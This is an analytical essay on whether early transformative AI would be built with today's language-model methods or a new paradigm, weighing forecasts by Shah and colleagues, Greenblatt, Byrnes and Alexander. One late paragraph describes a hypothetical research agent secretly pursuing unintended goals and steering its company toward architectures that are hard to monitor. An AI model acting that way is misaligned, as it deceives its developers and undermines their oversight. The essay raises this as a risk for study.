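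Shah and colleagues themselves raise the counterargument that developers may want cheaper methods. This counterargument gets stronger as costs rise. If a frontier training run costs $100 million and the cost grows 2.4-fold a year, a frontier run five years later will cost about $8 billion. A method that cut the cost by 90% would save $90 million on the first run and over $7 billion on the later one.

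They still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. This is probably right, but a small share of a very large budget can pay for a lot of exploration. The more serious obstacle to new methods may be that companies have to test them at small scale first, where they can look worse than they are. For example, a company that had compared transformers with convolutional networks on a million images would have kept the convolutional networks.

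### What happens if the assumption is wrong

For the DeepMind safety plan, wrongly ruling out a new paradigm would be a much more serious mistake than wrongly ruling out a stall in progress. If progress stalls, much of the research behind the plan loses its relevance, but AI also stays too weak for most of the harms the plan was meant to prevent. Shah and colleagues therefore expect the plan to "fail relatively gracefully" in that case. If a new paradigm replaces the current one, capabilities keep growing while many of the planned protections no longer fit the systems, and Shah and colleagues say they would have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. Even a fairly small chance of such a shift therefore deserves some preparation.

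However, a wall could also cause a shift to other methods. If Scott Alexander is right in Astral Codex Ten about how quickly the leading companies would turn to alternatives, the graceful failure might last only a few months. The danger would return with the first alternative that worked, and the safety plan would no longer be relevant.

Shah and colleagues admit that their argument against a shift isn't decisive, because paradigms have changed many times in the past and they can't know everything that AI researchers are working on. Their pragmatic reason for assuming continuity would be equally good whether the chance of a shift by 2030 were 5% or 40%. Only their claims about growth, investment and rivals are evidence of how likely a shift is, and they don't turn those claims into a probability.

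### Greenblatt's estimates

In the 2025 discussion, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models will have essentially scaled to AGI and been the key paradigm. By AGI he meant something like the full automation of AI research and development. He counted systems that start from a language model and are trained further by reinforcement learning on long tasks. He warned that he hadn't thought the estimate through and might change it substantially, but found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

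Greenblatt's category is narrower than DeepMind's. A system that learned entirely through trial and error, without starting from human text, would fall outside his category but inside the paradigm as Shah and colleagues define it. One could therefore accept Greenblatt's 65% figure and still think DeepMind's assumption is much more than 65% likely to hold.

The figure is also lower than we would expect if early arrival strongly implied today's methods. In the probability model's worked case, which has a slowdown after five years, current methods account for 75% of arrivals before 2035 if the lead time is six years and 50% if it is one year. A lead time of about four years gives 64%, close to Greenblatt's estimate of 65%. He didn't derive his estimate this way, but the comparison shows that it is compatible with new methods being fairly quick to develop.

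A commenter replied to Greenblatt that the cut-off year should be 2030 or 2032. The commenter argued that by then growth in computation will have to slow because chip makers will need to build new factories, and developers will be running out of easily available training data, so if language models still haven't automated AI research, that would be strong evidence that a new paradigm is needed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) lends some support to the point about factories, estimating that AI chips already took up about 15% of manufacturing capacity. But it suggests that AI progress wouldn't slow until two or three years after growth in computation did, which would favour 2032 over 2030.

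The probability depends on the cut-off date, even when the underlying forecast stays the same. With a four-year lead time, the worked case gives current methods 77% of arrivals before 2032 but 64% of arrivals before 2035, because new methods account for a larger share of arrivals in the later years. So 65% is probably too low as the chance that AGI arriving in 2029 would be a language model, and too high for AGI arriving in 2034.

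For superintelligence, Greenblatt's estimate falls to about 30%, and he said he felt even more confused about it. He didn't repeat the condition about 2035. If he meant it to apply, and if language models would have to reach AGI before superintelligence, his two figures imply a 46% chance that language models which reach AGI will also scale to superintelligence. So a planner who worries mainly about superintelligence can rely much less on the link between early arrival and today's methods than one who worries about the first AGI.

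One reason for the gap may be the amount of compute that further scaling would take. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, Greenblatt (2025) considered what scaling and better algorithms add once AI matches top humans. He thought that language models were gaining about one standard deviation of human performance for each tenfold increase in effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). At that rate, going far beyond the best humans would take several more tenfold increases, and another method might get there first. He could also imagine each tenfold increase adding four to six standard deviations by the time of AGI, which would make scaling much more attractive. AI systems would also be doing much of the research by then, and might find new methods themselves.

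A critic had started the discussion by guessing that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. The critic said many of them agree, when asked directly, that methods might change, but then answer every other question as if they won't. Greenblatt replied that he didn't feel strongly that language models would scale to superintelligence and that little in his views depended on it. He said most of his work assumes only that developers can train the systems and that the transition is relatively slow. His 30% estimate suggests that the critic overstated how firmly people hold the view. It can't show whether they plan for the other 70%, and the critic's main complaint was that they don't.

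Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance to a sudden jump in capabilities, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. This is well below the 35% he gives to AGI by other routes, so he seems to expect most changes of method to come gradually. He reasons that a new technology usually appears in a poor version before a good one. If that holds for AI, a serious rival to language models would probably be visible for some time before it replaced them, and DeepMind's failure to find one would be stronger evidence that none is coming soon.

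Explicit estimates like Greenblatt's are rare. The closest later one is Alexander's 25% chance of a new paradigm within three to five years. Alexander estimated the chance that someone discovers a new paradigm, whereas Greenblatt estimated how often an early AGI would come from an existing one. Converting one estimate into the other requires knowing how fast current methods are likely to succeed. If new methods arrive at 8% a year, as in the worked case, but with no lead time, current methods would need a success rate of about 15% a year to account for 65% of AGI arrivals, and the chance of AGI before 2035 would be 87%. If only half of the new methods could produce AGI, current methods would need about 7% a year, and the chance of AGI before 2035 would be 64%. Someone who accepts Alexander's short lead time can therefore agree with Greenblatt only if they are fairly optimistic about how soon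 language models will reach AGI.

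## The view that new methods are needed, and the dispute over how soon

Someone who thinks language models will never be enough for transformative AI can conclude that it won't arrive early, if they also assume that early arrival would require current methods. Many sceptics about short timelines reason this way, usually without stating that assumption.

The argument depends heavily on that premise. Write q for the chance that current methods ever produce transformative AI. Early arrival by current methods is only one of the ways they could succeed, so its probability can't be higher than q. It follows that

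P(early) ≤ q / P(M | early),

where M again means that developers used current methods. Take a sceptic who puts q at 20%. If 95% of early arrivals would use current methods, her chance of early arrival is at most 21%. If only half would, the limit rises to 40%, and if the share is 20% or less, there is no limit at all. Sceptics about language models therefore need a strong link between early arrival and today's methods, just as the safety researchers who study language models do.

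The probability model leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose there is a 20% chance that current methods can produce transformative AI, at a rate of 16% a year if they can, and that people discover new methods at a rate of 8% a year. If it takes six years to get from new methods to transformative AI, the chance of arrival within five years is 11%. If it takes no time, the chance is 40%. Both figures assume the same low chance that current methods can succeed, so most of the disagreement about dates must be about how soon new methods could be ready.

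### LeCun, Marcus and the AAAI survey

In early 2025, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that making language models bigger would not be enough for human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). Scott Alexander's 2026 post in Astral Codex Ten still presents LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as the standard examples of people who think AI research went wrong when it turned to language models.

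Neither position includes a date, and they differ in how far they would depart from today's methods. If LeCun is right that the first AGI may come from deep learning, most of today's chips, software and trained staff would still be useful, and the change might not take very long. Marcus has long argued for adding explicit symbols and rules, like those in ordinary computer programs. That would probably make less use of what companies have already built.

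LeCun also proposed his own design in a 2022 position paper. By one account, he guessed that getting from there to human-level AI would take at least twelve years, until 2034, and probably much longer. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who published a rival research plan the same year, reportedly gave a 25% chance of understanding the mind within eight years, by 2030. Understanding the mind may not be enough to build one, but not everyone who rejects language models expects a long wait.

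The best-known evidence that researchers share LeCun's doubts is a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers worked on between summer 2024 and spring 2025. It had 475 respondents, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). About two thirds were academics and just over half were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

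The 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which of the report's seventeen topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI, and the percentages for ethics and safety, such as 49.38% and 71.88%, are consistent with 160 respondents. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% comes from roughly 150 researchers who chose that topic. AAAI warns about this kind of self-selection in its results on embodied AI.

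The question's wording is also ambiguous. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models, and it could mean nearly all of machine learning or only making 2025's models bigger. On the narrow reading, someone who expects AGI in 2028 from a language model with a better memory could answer "very unlikely." Respondents may also have had different ideas of AGI in mind. And "unlikely" is compatible with a 10 or 20% chance, which is high enough to justify a lot of preparation.

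Fortune wrote that most academics in the field seem to back LeCun's view. That is a fair reading of the survey, but respondents weren't asked how soon a successor to current approaches would come, so their answers alone can't support a distant date. The 76% would include both a researcher who expects the successor in 2028 and one who expects it in 2080. The answers are also at least a year and a half old, so they can't reflect how far language models have come since.

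### A forecast of less than 0.1%

An essay posted online in October 2025 makes an extreme version of the backwards argument. Its author put the chance of AGI within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, citing the AAAI survey in support. The essay defines AGI as a system at least as good as humans at learning from few examples, working reliably, adapting to new problems and being creative. Under this demanding definition, an AI that did most jobs well but needed ten times as many examples as a person would not count as AGI, though it might still be transformative.

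Much of the essay is about the weaknesses of language models. The author argued that benchmarks reward memorised answers, that AI had done little for productivity, and that models were failing at "agentic" work (tasks that require many steps in software or the real world) and improving at it only slowly. The last two claims look weak now, since both are hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

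But the essay also contains the premise that the backwards argument depends on. The author expected a better paradigm to replace language models eventually, but thought that even if someone discovered it soon, it was extremely unlikely to get from first conception to working AGI within seven years. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AGI at the Astera Institute, objected to the seven-year claim. He agrees that language models won't scale to AGI, but pointed out that in 2018 they were little more than a paper or two, and that seven years later they were solving new problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which almost anyone in 2018 would have called an absurd prediction.

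The author answered that language models still weren't AGI after those seven years. If believers in short timelines are right that AGI needs another two to seven, the total is nine to fourteen years. This is a good reply to anyone who treats language models as proof that seven years is enough. But one case that takes nine years or more can't justify near-certainty that a different method would need more than seven, especially since that method would start with far more computation and better software.

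Byrnes also asked how anyone could know that the right method wasn't already ten years old and little known. The author conceded that the overall forecast depends on whether someone has already conceived the right paradigm, and how long ago, and called this basically unknowable. That concession seems hard to reconcile with the 0.1% estimate. A 2% chance that a suitable method already exists, combined with a 5% chance that developers finish it within seven years, gives 0.1% before counting language models or any new discovery. Byrnes wrote that he wouldn't have bothered to reply if the essay had given a figure below 20%.

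### Working through Alexander's rule

Alexander's estimates of when a new paradigm will arrive come from Lindy's Law, and one can derive them from a simple assumption. Suppose today is a random moment in the reign of the transformer. There is then a 25% chance that the reign is in its last quarter. A nine-year-old paradigm in its last quarter has at most three years left, since nine is three quarters of twelve. In general, if a paradigm has lasted a years, the chance of a successor within t years is

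t / (a + t).

Alexander doesn't write out this formula, but it reproduces his 25% chances within three years for the transformer (*a* = 9) and within about five years for deep learning (*a* = 16).

He notes that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in language models expect AGI to take. But he gives AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by then, while the believers' figures are central estimates. His own medians are nine and sixteen years, so someone who follows his rule should usually expect to wait longer than the believers do. His main conclusion still holds, because a 25% chance is enough to refute the claim that AGI is too far off to worry about.

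The result also depends on which event starts the clock:

| Event that starts the clock | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a successor within | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 36% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 24% |
| Backpropagation (about 1970) | 56 years | 19 years | 8% |

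The last row is not one of Alexander's. Backpropagation is the algorithm that trains networks with many layers, and researchers had worked out its essentials by about 1970. Alexander counts the transformer's age from its publication, but he counts deep learning's from around the time it began to work well, four decades after the central idea. If both ages are counted from the idea, a change as big as deep learning has a 25% chance of arriving within nineteen years instead of five. If both are counted from when the method began to work well, the transformer is younger than nine and its successor should come sooner. The rule doesn't specify which date to use, so it can't settle a dispute between someone who expects a new paradigm by 2030 and someone who expects it in the 2040s.

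Alexander treats Lindy's Law as an upper bound on the wait. New discoveries may get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, but in his view fields usually grow fast enough to compensate, and AI research has grown faster than any field before it. This argument is less convincing because most of the new researchers work on language models, so the number looking for alternatives may not have grown nearly as much.

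A new paradigm also might not be good enough for AGI, as noted in the probability model's discussion of discovery rates. Suppose half of new paradigms can produce AGI and developers need a year to scale one up. The chance that a new paradigm produces AGI within five years is then half the chance that someone discovers one within four, or about 15% for a change as big as the transformer and 10% for one as big as deep learning. These figures are rough, and the one half is a guess, but they show how much lower than the 25% a forecast of AGI could be.

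Under Alexander's rule, the expected wait for a successor to the transformer gets longer as the paradigm gets older, so the chance per year of a successor falls from 11% now to under 4% in eighteen years. The rule therefore makes early breaks more likely than many people assume, and late ones less likely. The original worked case in the probability model used a constant 8% chance per year. Replacing that with Alexander's falling rate, while keeping the six-year lead time, raises current methods' share of arrivals in 2050 from 27% to about 45%.

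His last argument affects the link more directly. In the past, he writes, when a paradigm stopped turning computation into results efficiently, a new one let scaling continue. He expects this to happen again, with a successor to language models starting where they leave off and improving at the same rate. People could then forecast AGI by extending the present trend without knowing which method will produce it. If he is right, the arrival date is only weak evidence about methods, since a change of method would hardly delay AGI. But that is a lot to infer from a few past transitions, and it requires a successor to be ready at about the time language models stall.

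### Byrnes and the sudden new paradigm

Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, but he is much more worried about what will replace them. He is the critic whose guess about the 95% of safety researchers started the 2025 discussion in which Greenblatt gave his estimates. He sets out his own view in Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise from unimpressive AI to superintelligence.)

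Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and his main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units, each with about six layers of cells, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but none has led to a simulation that does anything impressive, which suggests to Byrnes that nobody has discovered the right algorithm yet.

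The obvious objection is that someone would already have found an algorithm so powerful and so simple. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely arrive many years later than they could have, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also notes that the Riemann hypothesis could still turn out to have a short proof, though mathematicians have failed to prove it despite a million-dollar prize. These examples answer the claim that such an algorithm can't exist, but they are little help in judging how likely one is. The brain shows only that some algorithm works, not that it is simple by an engineer's standards.

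His other estimates are more unusual. He guesses that training a human-level AGI from scratch would take about as much computing power as one gaming graphics card provides, and about a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then afford it. He also thinks that once the new method produces anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 0 to 30 more person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, which is his upper limit for how long this stage would last. For comparison, he cites *AI 2027*, a scenario built around language models, in which the same progress takes millions of person-years.

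Byrnes bases this on how the two kinds of system learn. Language models imitate human text, so they become useful early, but he thinks they struggle to get much beyond what people already know. A brain-like system can't become competent by imitation, and would be unimpressive for a long time. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but little more to get it far above any human. In his view, developers of a brain-like AI would do nearly all the difficult work before anyone outside their small field noticed.

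In the probability model, Byrnes's view removes most of the lead time that outsiders can see. He still says that a new method takes a great deal of work to become relevant at all. But if that work happens in obscure papers and toy demonstrations, the absence of a visible rival to language models is little evidence about whether one will arrive in three years. This weakens one of DeepMind's arguments for expecting current methods to last, which was that Shah and colleagues knew of no competitor.

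In 2025 he wrote that the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years (between 2030 and 2050), though he stressed that nobody really knows. He tells people who think this is too soon that five years is also how long it took to get from the first large language models to GPT-4, and that deep learning was a backwater as recently as 2012. In reply to people who expect it sooner, he says that researchers could easily fail to find the algorithm for decades. His impression of current research made him doubt that anyone would succeed in under five years, though he didn't rule it out. He also thinks the difference between 5 and 25 years matters little for what to do now.

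Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, so on his view current methods have almost no chance of producing it at any date, and early arrival would not make them more likely to be the cause. Early arrival would still favor current methods for a reader who finds him mostly but not completely convincing. Suppose she gives a 5% chance that language models reach superintelligence, thinks that if they do it will be within five years, and gives new methods about a 10% chance in the same period. Current methods would then account for roughly a third of early arrivals and none of the later ones. Byrnes more or less agrees with her about the timing, since he expects to find out quite soon whether he is wrong about language models.

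In a February 2026 interview, he revised some of his claims about language models but kept his main forecast. He said he had been wrong to predict that they would "plateau", because they could keep improving in many ways without ever matching the brain in others, much as chess programs keep getting better at chess. Asked whether their progress had surprised him, he said he had never had a strong view, but would probably have guessed too low if forced to predict it. He still expected the new paradigm to go from obscurity to superintelligence within a year or two at most, but gave no new date for when this would begin.

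He also compared language models with humans, who started with no textbooks and built up mathematics, science and the modern economy over thousands of years. If we sealed millions of language models in a box for as long, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data, he thinks they wouldn't manage anything similar. They can work with a new idea while it is in the text in front of them, but he doubts that they can keep adding good new ideas to their parameters and then build on those.

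One commenter suggested getting round this by having a million copies of a model each collect a week of experience, then using the results to train the next model, much as each human generation teaches the next. Byrnes replied that this wasn't obviously crazy and might work a little, but he expected the models to make mistakes, lock them in through training, and then make worse mistakes as a result. Another commenter thought that checking the results against experiments and human reviewers would avoid much of the problem. I don't think argument can settle this, but companies have good reason to try it, so evidence should arrive before 2030. If the approach works well, it will remove the strongest reason to expect Byrnes's kind of break.

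Greenblatt, replying to *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a poor version of any new method to come before a good one. The early version might need a thousand times as much computation as the brain, and developers would run it in the huge data centres that already exist for language models. He therefore expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research. To get useful results sooner, developers could also combine the early version with a language model, or train it to rely on imitating people far more than the brain does.

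He also doubts that a method with a simple core would necessarily be quick to develop. He says the essentials of modern language models could be explained in about thirty pages, yet the models took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took many years to pass through the range of human skill. He estimates that even AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled human level to strongly superhuman. Byrnes had challenged his critics to name a bottleneck that could keep a promising new method from reaching superintelligence for hundreds of person-years. Greenblatt's answer is the slow work of making the algorithm efficient.

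Greenblatt's argument seems stronger to me, mainly because companies with enormous data centres wouldn't wait for an elegant version if a wasteful one already worked. But Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years doesn't have to be right for his view to cast doubt on the link between early arrival and today's methods. If the visible stage lasted two or three years instead of one, a method nobody takes seriously in 2026 could still produce the first superintelligence by 2030. Byrnes expects humans to find that method, with language models as one more research tool, so his argument doesn't depend on automated AI research.

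### Cheap computation

Another reason Greenblatt gives for expecting a new method fairly soon is that brain-scale experiments have become cheap, which would matter even if language models had never worked. He estimates very roughly that a brain performs 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations in a lifetime. A training run of that size cost about $200,000 in 2025, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A laboratory with a million dollars could then afford 33 such runs instead of five.

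This matters if people tend to discover how to build AGI around the time they can afford to experiment at the right scale. In an earlier forecast based on comparisons with biology, Ajeya Cotra considered the possibility that training AGI takes about as much computation as one human lifetime. Greenblatt notes that most of the probability she attached to this case falls within the next decade. Another participant asked why the right comparison was a lifetime and not the whole evolution of the brain. Greenblatt gave evolution some weight, but less, because it seems an extremely inefficient way to search for a design.

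The estimate of the brain's computation is just as uncertain. The October 2025 essay uses another common figure, about 10¹⁸ operations a second. Over thirty years this comes to around 10²⁷ operations, more than three thousand times Greenblatt's number. At his price, one run would cost over $600 million, and only a few companies could afford to experiment at that scale.

Greenblatt and Byrnes each give a reason to take an early break with today's methods seriously, but their arguments are in tension, so the two reasons can't simply be added together. Greenblatt argues that researchers have only recently crossed an important threshold. Byrnes thinks AGI needs about a fifteenth of the computation that Greenblatt assumes, which would have cost about $13,000 in 2025. If prices had been falling at the same rate before then, a run of that size would have cost $200,000 in about 2018. On Byrnes's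 view, then, computation stopped being the obstacle years ago and people still haven't found the algorithm, which is some evidence that it is hard to find.

On these grounds alone, Greenblatt would put the chance of AGI within ten years at no more than about 25%, and at around 20% if progress with language models stalled. Spread evenly, these figures imply an 11 to 13% chance within five years, all of it from new methods. That is close to the 10 to 15% that Alexander's rule gives if half of new paradigms are good enough, and more than a hundred times the figure in the October 2025 essay.

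## Whether automated AI research breaks the link

The main reason to expect early transformative AI to use current methods is that new ones take a long time to find and develop. But this research is slow because humans do it. If language models become good enough to do most of the work of developing their successors, they could also look for new methods, and might do decades of research in a few years.

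In the worked case of the probability model, the median wait for a new method is just under nine years, and development takes another six. Suppose a company uses current methods to build automated researchers by January 2028. It runs many thousands of copies, and some of them look for alternatives to language models. If this makes research ten times as fast, the median wait for a discovery falls to about ten months, and development takes about seven. Transformative AI could then arrive in the summer of 2029, built with a method that nobody had thought of in 2026.

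Research usually gets harder as a field uses up its easy discoveries. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that sustaining Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. AI could supply the extra researchers quickly. By the paper's figures, effective computation grows about tenfold a year, so a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. However, making research ten times faster is much harder than running ten times as many researchers, because some steps have to wait for others.

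### How automation changes the probabilities

The probability model needs one more quantity. Let q be the chance that a successor method displaces current ones after AI systems have automated AI research but before transformative AI arrives. (This is a different q from the one in the argument about sceptics.) If P(A) is the probability that developers used current methods to build the first automated researchers, the probability that transformative AI also uses them is

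P(M) = P(A) × (1 − q).

This assumes that developers who leave current methods don't go back to them.

The original reasons to expect current methods still apply to the first automated researchers, because humans have to build them, with partial help from AI. In the worked case, automated researchers built in 2029 would certainly use current methods, and those built in 2050 would have a 27% chance of using them. If transformative AI follows soon afterwards and q is 0.5, the two figures fall to 50% and about 14%. With a lead time of one year instead of six, the figure for the first five years falls from 57% to about 29%.

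Early arrival still favours current methods, because automation halves both probabilities. But a planner can no longer be confident that early transformative AI would use them. For her to be at least 80% confident, q would have to be 20% or lower, even if the first automated researchers were certain to be language models.

The value of q may also depend on the date. If automated researchers arrive early, current methods will probably still be improving fast and might reach transformative AI before anyone needs to replace them. If they arrive late, progress will probably have slowed, and Genewein and colleagues expect paradigm shifts mainly when the existing paradigm reaches its limits. If q were 0.3 in 2029 and 0.7 in 2050, the chance that transformative AI is built with current methods would be 70% in 2029 and 8% in 2050. For current methods to be more likely with late arrival, q would have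 to be above 0.73 in 2029 even if it were zero in 2050.

However, the link could reverse in the few years after AI research is automated. Suppose automated researchers arrive in 2028 and have a 50% chance of finding a successor to current methods that produces transformative AI in 2029. If they don't find one, current methods produce it, with equal chances of doing so in 2029 and in 2033. Current methods would then account for a third of arrivals in 2029 and all arrivals in 2033, so the earlier date would be evidence of a new method. If current methods were the faster route and successors sometimes took until 2033, the earlier date would still favour current methods. The direction of the link therefore depends on which route is faster once AI does the research, and today's lead times may be a poor guide to that.

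The value of q also depends heavily on what counts as a break. Automated researchers are very unlikely to abandon learning at scale within a year or two, so q is close to zero under the DeepMind safety plan's broad definition. They could much more easily replace the transformer or stop freezing a model's parameters after training, so q is higher if those changes count as breaks. Greenblatt's estimates of 65% for AGI and 30% for superintelligence imply a q of about 0.54 for his fairly broad category of systems that start from a language model, but only if q covers the whole period up to superintelligence.

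### How much research fits into the gap

We can also estimate q from the model's discovery rate. Suppose transformative AI arrives one year after automated research, and that automation speeds up discovery and development by the same factor. If that factor is ten, the year contains ten "research-years", or years of work at the human pace. A successor displaces current methods if the automated researchers discover it early enough in that year to finish developing it.

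| Speed of research compared with humans | q if development takes 1 research-year | q if development takes 6 research-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8% | 0% |
| 5 times | 27% | 0% |
| 10 times | 51% | 27% |
| 20 times | 78% | 67% |

A q of 0.5 therefore requires either very fast research or a longer gap. If transformative AI came five years after automated research and research ran twice as fast as today, the gap would also contain ten research-years, and the values of q would be the same as in the third row. The result depends mainly on how much more research it takes to get from automated researchers to transformative AI. If it takes only one or two research-years, current methods will probably still be in use however fast the research goes.

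Without automation, arrival in 2029 leaves only three years of research for developing a new method. Once AI does the research, an early arrival date no longer limits how much research can be done before then. The date is still some evidence about methods, but a planner also needs to know when automated research began and how much it achieved.

### Transformative AI might come first

All of this assumes that transformative AI comes after automated research. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) is about which large change AI will bring first. It describes three illustrative paths, which have different implications for methods.

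On the "silent intelligence explosion" path, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off a rapid increase in its abilities, with AI improving AI. The world still looks much like today's when AGI arrives, as in Karnofsky's nearcasting scenario. But the breakthrough or the research that follows could change how AI is built, so someone who plans for a world like today's can't assume that AGI will be built with today's methods.

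On the "turbocharged economy" path, AI agents take on increasingly ambitious tasks and drive growth in many industries. Research speeds up but still needs humans, and an intelligence explosion comes only later. If this growth is large enough to count as transformative, current methods could produce transformative AI before automated researchers can replace those methods.

The third path is "epistemics first", in which AI becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works mostly in the background, and more independent systems later connect to it. Forethought compares the possible result to literacy, computers or liberal democracy. This could probably happen with current methods too, though people might disagree about whether the change was as large as the industrial revolution.

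Suppose there is a 40% chance that transformative AI comes before automated research, and a 50% chance that it uses current methods if it comes afterwards (q = 0.5). If whichever comes first is certain to use current methods, the probability that transformative AI uses them is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. The result depends on how much economic change counts as transformative. A low threshold makes current methods more likely, but more powerful systems, which arrive later, could still use different methods.

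In December 2025, Forethought argued that the case for concentrating on a silent intelligence explosion is weak, because today's systems already seem close to what other large changes would need and technology rarely advances in big jumps. By November 2026 there was fairly good evidence that AI was speeding up AI research, which makes it somewhat harder to assume that the rest of the economy will change first. Still, a large speed-up in one industry could easily happen alongside large changes in others.

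### What automated researchers would work on

In their 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues expect that, for the foreseeable future, AI will help build better AI (recursive improvement) by doing "similar types of AI research as human researchers". They don't expect systems to edit their own parameters directly, for example, and leave the risks of such abilities to later work.

Human researchers invented the transformer, and AI that did everything they do, only faster, would look for new methods too. Continuity with today's methods is more likely if AI takes over only the routine parts of research. Shah and colleagues think AI is about to accelerate implementing experiments, creating datasets and building the models that score an AI's behaviour during training, which are all routine tasks. They also acknowledge that recursive improvement could produce capabilities their plan doesn't cover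 before anyone has developed protections against them. Their evidence for continuity runs to 2030 and is based on past trends. If AI automates research before then, far more research could happen by 2030 than those trends suggest.

Even very successful automated research might leave methods mostly unchanged. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three ways for AI to improve its successors, which are writing better code and designs, producing better training data, and organising groups of systems so that each specialises. Only better designs are likely to involve a break from today's methods, and most of those would be small refinements. Better data can achieve a lot without such a break. AlphaZero, for instance, became superhuman by learning from games against itself, without any change to its basic design. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic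 efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer.

The strongest argument for expecting a break does not require very capable language models. In an online discussion, one participant said they knew of no argument ruling out the following scenario. Developers scale language models up to a training run of about 10²⁹ arithmetic operations within a few years. The resulting model is clunky and unsuitable for many purposes, but just good enough to develop a better architecture within another one or two years. For example, it might generate practice problems with solutions, then train new versions of itself on whatever it found difficult. This would waste a lot of time and computation, but companies might still be able to afford it.

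If that's right, transformative AI could arrive early without language models becoming transformative themselves. A sceptic might give them a 10% chance of becoming transformative and a 40% chance of automating AI research. Much of her probability of early transformative AI would come from new methods that language models found. She could no longer argue that transformative AI will arrive late because language models won't become transformative, unless she also doubted that they could do the research.

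In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes gives two replies to the idea that language-model agents will find the new paradigm. He thinks they will be just another research tool, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. He also isn't sure he would care if they did find it. He regards the world before the new paradigm as a smaller problem that most alignment researchers already work on, and he wants to discuss what happens afterwards.

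His comparison with ordinary tools looks weaker now than it did in 2025, since AI seems to have contributed a lot to faster progress at Anthropic. But most of that contribution may be to work on language models, and AI could be much less useful for developing the brain-like algorithms Byrnes has in mind. His other reply doesn't help anyone who is counting on current methods, because safety researchers would face a new kind of system whether humans or AI discovered it. If humans have to find the new paradigm, Byrnes's range of 5 to 25 years is a reasonable guide, but if AI can find it, the paradigm could follow soon after AI research is automated.

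Systems trained on human writing may be unable to invent a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that such systems can recombine human concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. They imagine training a modern model on the same amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge that existed before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could arrive at general relativity without concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. No one has run this experiment, and inventing a successor to language models might require much less conceptual novelty, since the successor could combine ideas that already exist in separate papers.

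AI systems have already found new algorithms in some areas. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose and improve programs, discovered faster ways to multiply matrices. A computer can check a solution to that problem quickly, so AlphaEvolve can try many programs and discard the ones that fail. Testing a new learning method requires training a system with it, which takes far more computation, and results at small scale may not hold at larger scale. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that AI can invent new algorithms, but much weaker evidence that it can find a successor to language models.

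AI systems that do research might also prefer a new method for reasons of their own. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) considers an AI agent that sets a company's research direction while secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Such an agent could steer the company towards architectures that are hardest for people to monitor. There is no evidence that this has happened. If it did, the switch would be especially bad for safety research on current systems, because the agent would have chosen the new method partly to make that research less useful.

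### What the 2026 measurements show

The best independent evidence on automated research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had access to benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computation and staffing, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

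Their estimate that progress had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one treats the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

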